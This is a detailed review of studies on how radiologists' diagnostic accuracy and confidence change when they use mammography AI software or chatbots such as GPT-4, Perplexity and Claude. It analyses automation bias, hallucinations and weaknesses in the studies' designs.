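In real screening, radiologists seemed to treat software differently from a colleague. The ScreenTrustCAD trial in Stockholm used commercial software as an independent third reader alongside two radiologists for about 55,000 women. DOTmed reports that radiologists called back 4.6% of the women flagged only by the software and 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist. The researchers, quoted in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, warn that this behavior may reduce the software's benefit.

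The Stockholm figures are weaker evidence about labels than Gaube's experiment, because the software and the radiologists flagged different women. When only the software flagged a woman, two radiologists had already seen nothing worrying, whereas when only one radiologist flagged her, just one other radiologist had disagreed. Some of the dismissals may have been correct. The figures are still a reminder that doctors can also err by ignoring a computer that is right.

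### Cancers without a mark

Imaging software can also cause omission errors, for example when it leaves a cancer unmarked and the reader misses it. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied this with ten readers from the breast screening program of Britain's National Health Service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases unaided while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases with commercial software from the company Lunit. The researchers had chosen the cases to include many of the software's real errors: 14 cancers that it missed and 14 healthy cases that it wrongly marked.

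For the 14 cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software, or from about ten cancers found to between five and six. Unlike the figures from Dratsch's experiment, these compare the same people reading the same scans with and without advice, so they come closer to measuring the harm caused by wrong advice.

Oddly, on healthy cases that the software wrongly marked, the readers' specificity (the share they correctly left alone) rose from 21% to 39% when they had the software. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram that six of the ten readers wrongly marked as suspicious when unaided. With the software, only two did so, although it displayed three false marks. Those marks had low suspicion scores of 10% to 35%, which may have reassured the readers.

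Alternatively, the readers may have become more reluctant to call anything cancer in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Every reader did the unaided round first, so the design cannot rule out an effect of order.

The eye tracking suggests that the readers also searched a little less with the software. On the missed cancers, they made 0.44 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) per second with it and 0.47 without it. This drop of about 6% seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the cancers. Some readers may have looked at the tumor and dismissed it, as happened with many of the lung nodules in Kundel and Nodine's experiment.

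*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that readers' gaze changed only when the software was wrong. The readers could not have known when it was wrong, because a missed cancer and a healthy breast can both appear without a mark. Separating the effect of a missing mark from the effect of a hard case would require many healthy cases that the software correctly left unmarked, and the study had only six.

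The test also had a much higher share of cancers than ordinary screening does, at 40 of its 60 cases. The vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe estimates in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that about 0.4% of women in a North American screening population have the disease. He notes that readers miss more cancers as they become rarer, so the percentages from this test would probably be different in a clinic.

Correct marks from imaging software can improve a radiologist's search. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* describes an experiment in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI support, the radiologists spent more time on the areas containing real lesions, and their detection accuracy rose.

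Software that helps readers on average may still make the best readers worse. Roy and colleagues cite an older study of computer-aided detection by Povyakalo and colleagues. The software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points for the readers who were worst at telling cancer from healthy tissue, but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six who were best. Skill therefore does not protect readers in every setting, although the most experienced readers in Dratsch's experiment resisted wrong advice best.

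### From marks to conversation

These experiments suggest that doctors, including experienced ones who say they distrust AI, will sometimes accept a chatbot's mistakes. The results for unmarked cancers also give more reason to worry about omissions, such as a disease missing from a chatbot's list.

These percentages do not apply directly to chatbots, because in most of the experiments the advice appeared whether or not the doctor wanted it, whereas a chatbot answers only when asked. Gaube and colleagues suggest that doctors might rely less on advice they have to request, since people often discount advice when they are free to choose whether to use it, but they did not test this.

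Most of the advice also lacked written reasons. Gaube's experiment came closest to providing them, because the researchers accompanied its wrong diagnoses with short lists of plausible findings designed to support them. But the lists did not explain why one disease fitted better than another, as a chatbot can. A radiologist can check a box drawn on an image by looking inside it. Sánchez proposes that checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as working it out independently, which would make a chatbot's errors harder to catch. This is still a hypothesis, although researchers have since planted errors in chatbots' advice too.

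The doctors in these experiments also could not question the adviser. A radiologist who doubts a chatbot's suggestion of multiple sclerosis can ask which features would make that diagnosis less likely and look for them on the scan. The answer might reveal the mistake, or it might add plausible reasons for the wrong diagnosis.

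## The first reading-room trials of GPT-4, in Aachen and Munich

In May and June 2023, six radiology residents at University Hospital Aachen in Germany could ask ChatGPT whatever they liked while they read scans. *The virtual reference radiologist* (Siepmann, Huppertz and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which was apparently the first to let radiologists converse freely with a chatbot while interpreting images. In November 2023, Kim and colleagues began their brain MRI study in Munich.

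Both teams used OpenAI's GPT-4, and the residents had to describe the images to it in words. With its help, the residents in Aachen became clearly more confident but at most slightly more accurate. The Munich residents' accuracy improved, but their confidence did not.

### Forty studies read twice

The Aachen team chose ten X-ray, ten CT, ten MRI and ten angiography studies from the hospital's archive, all with unequivocal findings. Angiography uses injected dye to show blood vessels. The diagnoses ranged from Osgood-Schlatter disease, a common cause of knee pain in teenagers, to a rare disorder in which tiny stones form in the lungs. Each study came with a one-line description of the patient, such as a 31-year-old man with wrist pain.

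Two of the residents had up to one year of experience, two had between one and four years, and two had more than four. In the first session they read the 40 studies alone, without textbooks or web searches. For each study they listed up to three diagnoses in order of likelihood and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In the second session they read the same studies with ChatGPT as their only reference. The team showed them how to use ChatGPT but gave no advice on wording prompts or spotting hallucinations, to see how they would use it naturally.

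The six residents produced 240 readings in each session. They listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 181 readings (75.4%) without ChatGPT and 188 (78.3%) with it. Correct first choices rose from 154 to 163. Neither difference was statistically significant.

A statistical model in the supplement by Siepmann and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT multiplied the odds of having the correct diagnosis among the top three by 1.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.86. For a resident who is right 75% of the time alone, that interval corresponds to being right between about 70% and about 85% of the time with ChatGPT. The experiment therefore could not rule out either modest harm or a substantial benefit.

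### What the residents asked

The residents consulted ChatGPT in 77.5% of the second readings and sent it 309 prompts. They asked for possible diagnoses in 217 prompts and how a disease looks on a scan in 101, with some prompts covering both. They sent a single prompt in 42.5% of all second readings and two or more in about a third.

Some prompts described a finding and asked what it could be. Others tested an idea the resident already had. One resident, looking at dark oval shapes in the fluid of a swollen knee, asked whether they could be gout crystals. Another asked for a reminder of which arteries run through the thigh.

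Siepmann and colleagues classified 23 responses (7.4%) as hallucinations, using a broad definition that covered false statements and answers that ignored something in the prompt. Some of the errors were trivial, such as calling a type of CT "a special MRI technique". Others concerned the disease the patient had. One young man had fever, weight loss, high blood calcium and fine speckles throughout his lungs, all caused by tuberculosis. ChatGPT suggested tuberculosis but added that high calcium is rather rare in that disease. Siepmann and colleagues describe it as common, so a resident who believed ChatGPT would have counted the high calcium as evidence against the correct diagnosis.

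A resident described the pattern in the spine of a man with osteopetrosis, a disorder that makes bones abnormally dense, and asked ChatGPT what the pattern was called. ChatGPT correctly called it the "sandwich vertebra" sign but linked it to a different bone disease. This error is harder to catch than a wholly wrong answer, because a resident who looks up the name will find that it fits the scan.

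Siepmann and colleagues judged that the hallucinations did not harm the lists of possible diagnoses, although some of the hallucinations were themselves such lists. In one case, a 32-year-old woman had had lung infections since childhood, and a resident told ChatGPT that part of her lung received its blood from the aorta. This is the main clue to pulmonary sequestration, a piece of lung tissue with its own blood supply and no normal connection to the airways. ChatGPT listed three diseases that explain repeated infections but not the blood supply from the aorta.

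### Twelve corrections and four reversals

In the paper's example of a correction, which involves the same woman, a resident replaced a wrong diagnosis with pulmonary sequestration after consulting ChatGPT. Siepmann and colleagues counted 12 corrections among the 240 pairs of readings, most involving rare diseases with distinctive features that the resident had not considered at first.

They also counted four harmful reversals, in two X-ray studies, one MRI and one angiogram. In these cases the residents seem to have accepted ChatGPT's often generic suggestions over their own more specific diagnoses.

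One reversal involved a 38-year-old woman whose liver mass had turned up by chance on an ultrasound scan. Reading her MRI without ChatGPT, a resident correctly ranked focal nodular hyperplasia, a benign growth that seldom needs treatment, as the most likely diagnosis. After consulting ChatGPT, the resident moved it to second place. The researchers thought the chatbot's response was the most likely reason.

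ChatGPT's descriptions of this disease were unreliable. When a resident asked about liver masses in fairly young women, it described the growth as equal to or slightly darker than the surrounding liver on one type of MRI image, when it is equal or slightly brighter. In another conversation, it said the growth loses injected dye quickly, which is more typical of liver cancer. Either error could make the right diagnosis look like a poor match for the scan, which might explain the reversal, but the paper does not make that connection.

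The counts are slightly inconsistent. Twelve corrections minus four reversals is a net gain of eight, but correct top-three lists rose by seven and correct first choices by nine. The liver case suggests that the researchers counted by first choice, since the right diagnosis never left the resident's top three. By that rule, four reversals would require 13 corrections, not 12. The discrepancy is too small to change the result, but the counts are best treated as approximate.

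The four reversals amount to about 3% of the residents' 154 correct first choices. In Milan, where Pesapane's team altered the software's ratings, radiologists abandoned more than a third of their correct answers. The two figures are not comparable because the Milan figure comes only from readings with wrong advice, whereas much of ChatGPT's advice in Aachen was presumably right, and in some readings the residents did not ask for any. Siepmann and colleagues did not score ChatGPT's lists for accuracy, so the Aachen figure does not show how well the residents resisted a wrong list.

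### Confidence without accuracy

With ChatGPT, the residents' average confidence rose by about half a point on the five-point scale, far more than chance would explain. The table shows this rise alongside their accuracy, with all four types of scan combined. Each row covers two residents and 80 readings per session.

| Residents' experience | Correct top three, alone | Correct top three, with ChatGPT | Confidence, alone | Confidence, with ChatGPT |
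|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 year | 48 | 55 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 1 to 4 years | 63 | 62 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| More than 4 years | 70 | 71 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The middle group gained almost as much confidence as the beginners but got one fewer case right. On X-rays, its confidence rose from 3.5 to 4.25 while its correct answers fell from 16 to 14 out of 20. The most experienced residents were the most accurate and the least confident, and ChatGPT hardly changed their accuracy or confidence. With only two people in each group, one habitually cautious resident could account for much of that pattern.

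A resident who has the right diagnosis and then sees it at the top of ChatGPT's list has some reason to feel more confident. But he may feel equally reassured about a wrong diagnosis and see no need to ask a colleague. The confidence averages combine right and wrong answers, so they cannot show whether the residents got better at recognizing their own errors or became more confident about everything.

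The residents rated the tool 4.5 out of 5 for ease of use and 3.6 for trust, but only 2.8 for usefulness. As with the radiologists in Gaube's experiment, their opinion of the tool poorly reflected its effect on them.

### The problem of the second look

All six residents read the studies first alone and then with ChatGPT, an average of 6.3 days later (range 0 to 18 days). Nobody reread the studies without ChatGPT, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of a second reading.

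The results don't show how many of the seven extra correct top-three lists were due to ChatGPT. A second unaided reading might have produced 181 correct lists again, in which case all seven were, or it might have produced 185, in which case only three were. Any gain in confidence is also hard to attribute to ChatGPT, since a resident may feel surer of a scan simply because she has seen it before.

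The individual changes are just as hard to attribute. Radiologists sometimes read the same scan differently on different days, so some corrections and some reversals would probably have happened anyway. The residents did not consult ChatGPT in about 54 of the second readings, so any change of diagnosis in those must have come from the second look. But they chose when not to consult it, presumably in easier cases, so these readings would make a poor comparison group.

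The usual remedy, as Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018) explain in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, is to have half of the readers start with the aid and half without it, so that any advantage of going second benefits both conditions equally. They reviewed 110 reader experiments and found 68 in which memory could have biased the results. Of these, 22 balanced the order this way, and 15 showed at least one condition in the same order to every reader. Where researchers left a gap between readings, the median was about two weeks. In one study cited in the review, conscious memory of the images took 50 days to disappear.

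Radiologists can remember patients over shorter intervals. In *Radiologists’ memory as a data protection risk* (Fink, Römer and colleagues, 2026), 33 radiologists each read ten chest X-rays. After a median of 35 hours, they saw later X-rays of six of those patients, mixed with X-rays of six new ones. They recognized half of the repeat patients and wrongly thought they had seen a fifth of the new ones before. The Aachen residents saw the same images again, and many of the diseases were striking, so their memory was probably better. Siepmann and colleagues themselves think the residents remembered many of the cases.

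They defend the design by arguing that a radiologist in practice would also read the scan first and then consult the chatbot. That is fair, but the consultation would normally follow within minutes, so it would be more realistic to have the resident answer, open ChatGPT at once and answer again. Haygood and colleagues do not consider memory a source of bias in such designs, because the reader is supposed to have the first reading in mind. But the resident would spend more time on the case, so a comparison group that reconsiders its answers without the chatbot would still be useful. Later work has also put the unaided reading first, including *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists’ Diagnostic Performance*, a study of 127 brain tumors.

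### The crossover in Munich

Kim and colleagues avoided the second look by showing each resident every case only once. They divided their 40 brain MRI cases into two sets of 20 and the six residents into two groups. One group used ordinary web search for the first set and Perplexity for the second, and the other group did the reverse. In this crossover design, each case was read equally often with both methods and each resident used both, so neither an easy set nor a strong resident could favor one method.

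The cases were uncommon enough that a resident would need to look things up. Tissue samples had confirmed the diagnosis in 17 cases, and two neuroradiologists had agreed on it in the other 23. The residents had spent an average of six months reading brain MRI. Before using Perplexity, they trained for 10 to 15 minutes with three sample cases.

The residents could also search the web while using Perplexity, so the experiment compared web search with web search plus a chatbot. They typically checked the chatbot's suggestions elsewhere, by comparing the scan with sample images of the disease. Specialist websites such as Radiopaedia worked better for this than Perplexity.

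The residents' top three included the correct diagnosis in 70 of 114 readings with Perplexity (61.4%) and 53 of 114 with web search alone (46.5%). If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The result held when the researchers allowed for differences between residents and between cases. With both methods, readings took just over seven minutes and median confidence was 3 out of 5.

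The benefit may be smaller than the headline figures. An early version of the paper, posted in February 2024, included only 20 cases. In it, Kim and colleagues reported 38 correct readings out of 59 with Perplexity and 25 out of 59 without it, a gap of 22 percentage points. The gap shrank to 15 points when they doubled the number of cases, so the added cases probably showed a much weaker effect. They also changed their rules for excluding readings between the two versions, so the results can't be compared exactly.

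The final version excludes 12 of the 240 readings. In nine of these, the resident had confidently made the correct diagnosis without any research. Excluding those nine keeps the comparison to cases where a resident needs help, but it also removes cases where a chatbot could only have done harm.

### Where the right diagnosis got lost

The table shows where the correct diagnosis appeared in the 113 readings for which Perplexity's logs were available.

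| | In the chatbot's responses | Not in the chatbot's responses |
|---|---|---|
| **In the resident's top three** | 60 | 10 |
| **Not in the resident's top three** | 13 | 30 |

Kim and colleagues describe the 60 cases as ones in which the chatbot helped the resident find the diagnosis. That probably overstates the chatbot's help. Residents using web search alone were right almost half of the time, so they would presumably have diagnosed many of the 60 correctly without Perplexity.

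In the 13 cases, Perplexity listed the correct diagnosis but the resident left it out. The length of the lists may be partly to blame. Perplexity named an average of 7.6 diseases per case, and the residents could submit only three. Picking three at random from a list that contained the correct diagnosis would include it about 40% of the time. The residents included it 82% of the time, so they were clearly choosing with some skill. A better model would not necessarily prevent the remaining omissions.

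In the 10 cases, the resident reached the correct diagnosis although the chatbot never named it, which Kim and colleagues attribute to further web searches. The residents thus added almost as many correct diagnoses as they discarded, and finished with 70 correct to the chatbot's 73. But the chatbot's lists were much longer, so the similar scores do not mean that the residents added nothing.

In the remaining 30, neither the chatbot nor the resident found the answer. A poor description could cause such a failure. The residents gave inaccurate descriptions in 9.2% of cases. They also sometimes left out a key feature, such as the bubbly appearance of a multinodular and vacuolating neuronal tumor, and got only vague suggestions from the chatbot.

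The hallucination rate in Munich was 5.4% of responses, slightly lower than the 7.4% in Aachen. Hallucinations affected 11.5% of the Munich cases because the residents sent about two queries per case. Perplexity therefore hallucinated even though it could search the web and cite its sources.

### A ten-minute tutorial

If poor descriptions were part of the problem, better instruction should help. *Boosting LLM-assisted diagnosis*, from the same Munich group, tested this in 2024 with nine residents who averaged two months' experience in neuroradiology. Each read three sets of ten cases: one with web search, one with Perplexity and no training, and one with Perplexity after a tutorial of at most ten minutes.

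The tutorial instructed the residents to describe the finding in detail, especially its location, to include only relevant medical history, and to avoid loaded words such as "juxtacortical". They also received a template that assigned the model the role of a senior neuroradiologist and requested a table of the three most likely diagnoses, each with an explanation.

| | Web search | Perplexity, untrained | Perplexity, after tutorial |
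|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis in top three | 32.2% | 44.8% | 62.5% |
| Confidence of 4 or 5 | 18% | 31% | 54% |

The improvement after the tutorial was statistically significant, but the difference between web search and untrained use of Perplexity was not. The researchers suggest that the residents in the earlier Munich study did better because their sample prompts amounted to basic training. But there is little difference to explain, since Perplexity's advantage over web search was 13 percentage points without training and 15 in the earlier study. The earlier study also had more readings, so a gap of that size was more likely to reach statistical significance.

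The residents' confidence rose significantly as soon as they had the chatbot, before the tutorial. Their accuracy probably rose too, but a count of right and wrong answers can miss a change that a five-point rating reveals.

The tutorial's own effect is less certain than it appears from the table. All nine residents went through the three conditions in the same order between March and May. They never saw a case twice, so they could not have improved by remembering cases, but two months into neuroradiology they may have been learning quickly. By the third session they had also already used Perplexity. A group that used it twice without a tutorial would have shown how much of the improvement came from practice.

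The researchers had also drawn their tips from two earlier studies that used many of the same scans. One of these included all 30 cases, and the study by Kim and colleagues included 20. The residents had not seen the cases before, but the tips may have suited those cases unusually well. A fairer test would use scans from another hospital.

Hallucinations occurred in 4.6% of queries before the ten-minute tutorial on prompting and 5.7% after it. Some residents still struggled to describe the images because they did not know enough about brain anatomy, which the tutorial was unlikely to teach them.

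### Why the two cities differed

The Aachen residents had no references in their first session, while the Munich residents could search the web in both conditions. This alone should have made ChatGPT look better in Aachen, where it was compared with having nothing to consult, so the other differences between the trials must have outweighed it. The ban on other references may also have worked against ChatGPT, because the Aachen residents could not compare its suggestions with sample images the way the Munich residents did.

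Case difficulty probably mattered a great deal. The Aachen residents were right in three quarters of cases on their own, and the two most experienced got all 20 of their CT readings right in both sessions, so a chatbot could not have improved their accuracy on those. In Munich, residents using web search were right in fewer than half of the cases, which left far more errors to correct.

Kim and colleagues emphasize the readers' experience. The beginners in Aachen improved by nine percentage points, closer to the result in Munich, while their seniors hardly changed. In later work summarized in *LLM support in brain MRI shows an expertise paradox*, less experienced readers also gained more. But experience and case difficulty are hard to separate, because a case that is difficult for a beginner may be routine for someone with four more years of training.

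The Munich team also marked each finding with an arrow, whereas the Aachen residents had to find the abnormality themselves. Siepmann and colleagues note that ChatGPT could not make up for findings a resident overlooked or described badly. The arrows helped the Munich residents with both methods, so they did not directly favour Perplexity, but they limited the comparison to the part of the work in which a text-based chatbot can help. Since most errors in radiology are missed abnormalities, the gain in an ordinary reading room would probably be smaller than 15 points.

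The choice of comparison may also explain the results for confidence. The Aachen residents had at first only their own judgement, so any reference, whether a chatbot or a search engine, might have reassured them, and they also had the reassurance of a second look. The Munich residents had something to consult in both conditions, and their confidence was the same in both. The tutorial study does not fit this explanation neatly, because its residents were more confident with Perplexity than with web search. However, they always used Perplexity later, when they had more practice.

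## Which readers gain from a chatbot's suggestions

The trials in Aachen and Munich offered some evidence that beginners gain more from a chatbot than experienced readers do, but the two teams used different scans and tested only residents. Severin Schramm and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich made a fairer comparison by giving the same scans to readers at several levels of experience. Their study, which *Radiology* published in May 2026, included four neuroradiologists, who specialize in the brain and spine, four radiology residents, and four neurology or neurosurgery residents with no formal training in radiology.

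All 12 readers read the same 40 brain MRI scans, which were difficult enough for a specialist exam. For each scan, the reader typed a description of the main finding and listed up to three diagnoses. GPT-4.1 then received that description with a short patient history and suggested its own top three. The reader could then revise the original list. This design comes closer to showing what the advice changed than the study by Kim and colleagues, in which residents gave only a final answer. The team also ran the descriptions through two other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

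The figures in the table, reported by AuntMinnieEurope, are the shares of lists that included the correct diagnosis.

| Readers | The three models, using the reader's description | Reader alone | Reader with GPT-4.1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurology and neurosurgery residents | 63.2–67.1% | 43.2% | 62.6% | 19.4 |
| Radiology residents | 71.8–77.6% | 59.6% | 74.4% | 14.7 |
| Neuroradiologists | 78.8–83.8% | 83.1% | 87.5% | 4.4 |

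The models did better with descriptions from more experienced readers, but those readers gained less from the suggestions. The neuroradiologists' gain was not statistically significant. The radiology residents' gain was almost the same as the 15-point advantage over web search that Kim and colleagues found.

Comparing the first two columns helps explain this pattern, which an early version of the paper called *The Expertise Paradox* in its title. With the neurology and neurosurgery residents' descriptions, the models were right at least 20 percentage points more often than the residents themselves. The neuroradiologists wrote the best prompts, but the models given those prompts were right only about as often as the neuroradiologists had been alone.

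### From description to diagnosis

Independent experts rated each description for correctness and completeness, and both ratings rose with the reader's experience. Completeness matters because a correct description can still omit the one detail that would identify the disease. The radiology residents' descriptions were mostly correct but less complete than the neuroradiologists', while the neurology and neurosurgery residents scored lowest on both measures.

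One patient had a subependymal giant cell astrocytoma, a slow-growing brain tumor that occurs mostly in people with the genetic disorder tuberous sclerosis. GPT-4.1 suggested the correct diagnosis from a neuroradiologist's description, but apparently not from a less experienced reader's description. Neither reader's answer improved.

Two invented descriptions show how this could happen. Suppose a resident writes that there is "a mass in the ventricle that takes up contrast", a ventricle being one of the brain's fluid-filled chambers. Many tumors fit that description, so the model lists three others and leaves out SEGA, which the resident hasn't considered either. He finds nothing on the list that looks better than his own diagnoses and submits them unchanged.

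A neuroradiologist describes a mass on the same scan at the opening between two ventricles, with small calcified nodules along their walls. The nodules suggest tuberous sclerosis, so the model lists SEGA first. But she probably mentioned the nodules because she knew what they meant. If so, SEGA was already on her list, and the model only confirmed it.

A chatbot can sometimes suggest the correct diagnosis even from a weaker description. For a patient with PML, a brain infection, GPT-4.1 suggested the correct diagnosis from both a neuroradiologist's description and a neurosurgery resident's. Only the resident's answer improved, though their confidence remained low.

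The models did better with the experts' descriptions, and easier cases cannot explain this because everyone described the same scans. However, an expert who already suspects a disease may choose words that point to it, so the model's suggestion may partly repeat her own diagnosis. Comparing readers at different levels of expertise cannot show how much of the higher accuracy comes from this and how much from more careful descriptions.

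Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, gave DeepSeek-R1 the written findings from 4,293 brain MRI reports at three Chinese hospitals. The model identified every diagnosis correctly in 72.0% of reports when it used the original text, and in 87.1% when another model had rearranged the findings into a standard format and the researchers had added the patient's history. So the presentation of the findings and the patient's history both matter, even when the same radiologist has examined the scan. But the new format grouped the findings to match possible diagnoses, so the rearrangement may already have done part of the diagnosis.

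Chatbots were also more accurate when experts described chest cases. In a study by Song and colleagues, published in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in May 2026, five thoracic radiologists and five residents described 93 complex cases. Gemini 3.0 Pro then ranked five possible diagnoses from each description without seeing the images. According to Omnicuris, it was right 67.3% of the time with the radiologists' descriptions and 60.4% with the residents'. The gap of about seven points is close to the one between neuroradiologists and radiology residents in Munich, although the model and the part of the body were different.

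OC Academy's *Can AI Outperform Human Radiologists in Diagnostic Reasoning?* (2026) reports that Gemini's accuracy was only 52.7% when it received the images instead of a description. Even a resident's description led to more accurate diagnoses than the images did. *Impact of Multimodal Prompt Elements on Diagnostic Performance of GPT-4V*, an earlier experiment by Schramm, Preis and colleagues, similarly concluded that written descriptions of the findings played a critical role when GPT-4V, which also accepts images, diagnosed difficult brain scans.

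### Do experts ignore good suggestions?

The small gain among neuroradiologists could mean that they dismissed good advice, or that they seldom needed it. A reader who is right 83% of the time can improve by at most 17 percentage points, and one who is right 43% of the time by up to 57. Because of this ceiling effect, less accurate readers would gain more even if everyone used the suggestions equally well.

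Most of the difference in gains between the groups disappears when each gain is divided by the share of cases the group had missed. On that measure, GPT-4.1's suggestions removed 34% of the misses by neurology and neurosurgery residents, 36% of those by radiology residents and 26% of those by neuroradiologists.

The remaining difference rests on very few cases. Four neuroradiologists read 40 scans each and gave 160 answers, of which about 27 were wrong before the chatbot's advice and 20 after it. If their errors had fallen at the same rate as the residents', they would have made nine or ten fewer errors instead of seven fewer. One neuroradiologist who distrusted chatbots could account for that difference.

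*The Expertise Paradox* also reports that, in a statistical model, benefit fell with experience (β = −0.10, p = 0.005). On the usual log-odds scale, each extra year of radiology experience lowered the odds of a more favourable change in a reader's answer by about 10%. The model adjusted for differences between readers and between cases, but not for whether the reader was already right. It therefore confirms that experts gained less, but it doesn't show that they used the advice less well.

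To find out whether experts ignored good suggestions, we would need to know how often GPT-4.1 was right when they were wrong. Suppose it was right in 80% of their cases and its mistakes were independent of theirs. It would then have suggested the correct diagnosis in about 22 of the 27 cases they missed, and a net gain of seven would mean they had failed to benefit from most of its correct suggestions.

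But the mistakes were almost certainly related. A scan that a neuroradiologist gets wrong is likely to be hard for a model too, and GPT-4.1 had to work from her description, including any misreadings. The number of useful suggestions was therefore probably well below 22, and possibly not much above seven. Some readers in the study rejected correct suggestions, so experts may have missed some of the benefit, but the overall percentages cannot show how much.

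A better test would use scans hard enough that the neuroradiologists also started at around 60%. A ceiling effect could then no longer explain a smaller gain than the residents'. A stronger model might also increase the experts' gain, because it could infer more from the same description. A comparison group that saw no suggestions would help too, as it would have in Aachen.

The thoracic study does not settle the matter either. With Gemini's suggestions, the residents' accuracy rose from 56.8% to 65.2%, while the radiologists' did not change significantly. The residents using Gemini also did better than Gemini did alone when given their descriptions. If the researchers scored the residents and Gemini in the same way, the residents must have accepted some correct suggestions and rejected some wrong ones. Residents can evidently benefit from a model that is only slightly more accurate than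 they are, as long as they and the model make different mistakes.

Conventional imaging software has produced a similar but less regular pattern. In a preliminary study from Singapore, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, software raised sensitivity by 4.7 percentage points among junior residents, 8.7 among senior residents and 2.0 among consultants, whose gain was not statistically significant. The two groups of residents had almost the same sensitivity without the software (56.9% and 55.4%), so room for improvement cannot explain why the seniors gained more. They may have been better at judging the software's marks, but the figures are uncertain enough that the difference could be due to chance.

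### Advice based on someone else's reading

Experts gained considerably more in *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists’ Diagnostic Performance*, a study of brain tumors at Chonnam National University in South Korea. Two board-certified neuroradiologists and three trainees diagnosed 127 tumors whose type had been confirmed from tissue samples. For each patient, they saw one slide of selected MRI images, with the patient's age and sex, and listed up to three diagnoses. They could then revise their list after seeing one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

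| | First choice correct, alone | First choice correct, with Claude | Top three correct, alone | Top three correct, with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroradiologists | 69.3% | 71.3% | 80.7% | 90.2% |
| Trainees | 48.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% | 81.1% |
| Claude without a reader | 50.4% | | 85.0% | |

The suggestions removed about half of the misses in both groups by the top-three measure, so the neuroradiologists used them as effectively as the trainees did. The neuroradiologists' first choices hardly changed, which was sensible because Claude's first choice was right much less often than theirs. They seem to have used its list as a reminder of other possibilities. A reader who had named only one or two diagnoses could add one from Claude without dropping any, so the top-three score may overstate the effect on what a radiologist would conclude.

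The trainees scored 81.1%, about the same as the unaided neuroradiologists (80.7%) but below Claude alone (85.0%), so they would have scored higher by copying Claude's list. When only the first choice counted, however, the trainees scored well above Claude, so copying its ranking would have lowered their score.

These gains overstate what a radiologist should expect from a chatbot, because Claude had information that the readers lacked. It received the same slide as the readers, plus a structured report by a neuroradiologist with ten years' experience. The neuroradiologist had reviewed the full MRI examination and recorded features such as the tumor's shape, contrast uptake, bleeding and calcification.

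Suppose a tumor contains calcium that is visible in the full examination but not on the slide. A radiologist's report mentions the calcium, so Claude lists oligodendroglioma, which often calcifies, and a trainee adds it to her list. The study counts this correction as a benefit of the model, although the crucial observation came from the radiologist and the trainee might have reached the same diagnosis from the report alone.

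The design inflates the benefit. Readers saw only one slide, which probably lowered their unaided accuracy and left more room for improvement, and the expert's report made Claude's advice better. A radiologist consulting a chatbot at work would normally have the whole examination but no second expert to describe it. According to the paper, some features in the report may have given away the tumor type.

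A third condition, in which readers received the structured report but no suggestions, would have shown how much Claude added. Without it, the Munich study is a better guide to ordinary use, because GPT-4.1 had only what each reader had noticed and written down. The neuroradiologists in Munich gained 4.4 points, compared with 9.5 points in South Korea. The difference in information may explain much of that gap, but so might the different scans and the small number of readers. The South Korean analysis also did not fully account for differences between the five readers, so it probably overstates the statistical significance of its results.

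### Who loses correct diagnoses?

A small average gain could mask serious losses among experts, who have more correct answers to lose. In Munich, the neuroradiologists started with about 133 correct lists and the neurology and neurosurgery residents with about 69. If bad suggestions had led every group to abandon 5% of its correct diagnoses, the neuroradiologists would have lost about seven, as many as their entire net gain, and the residents about three.

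The Munich readers made fewer harmful reversals than corrections, but with only four readers, there were too few reversals to compare levels of experience reliably. The South Korean researchers did not test for over-reliance, and their averages do not separate corrections from reversals. According to the introduction to a podcast on the thoracic study (AJR, 2026), using a language model can improve or hinder performance.

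In a study by Wang and colleagues, three junior and three senior radiologists made diagnoses from the written findings in 500 brain MRI reports, first alone and again six weeks later with DeepSeek-R1's diagnoses and reasoning. One junior radiologist mistook a brain abscess, a pocket of infection, for a tumor the first time and corrected the diagnosis the second time.

The juniors changed 30.0% of their diagnoses and the seniors 21.2%. The overall figures, which seem to be averages of the two groups, are 128 changed diagnoses, 104 for the better and 24 for the worse. The difference of 80 matches the reported rise in accuracy of 16 percentage points, so the 24 were probably right diagnoses changed to wrong ones. That would be about 6% of the diagnoses that were right at first, though some of these may have changed only because the radiologists read the findings again.

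Most changes were improvements in both groups, but juniors made changes more often, which gave them more chances to go wrong as well as right. They did not improve on subarachnoid hemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain that DeepSeek-R1 sometimes mistook for another type. Wang and colleagues suspect that the juniors relied too heavily on the model's answer. The radiologists never looked at the scans, so they could not check that answer against an image.

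Other evidence also suggests that inexperienced readers are more vulnerable to wrong suggestions. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe describes an MIT study in which non-experts tended to trust wrong diagnostic advice, while clinicians were more likely to notice the mistake. The gap in expertise between those groups is much wider than the gap between a resident and a specialist. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that expertise also offered some protection against wrong suggestions in chest imaging.

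None of these studies shows what happens to trainees after months of using a chatbot. A resident who sees SEGA on a chatbot's list may look it up and recognize it in the next patient who has it. Or he may stop listing possible diagnoses himself because the chatbot will supply them. His accuracy with the chatbot could be excellent in both cases, so it would not show which had happened.

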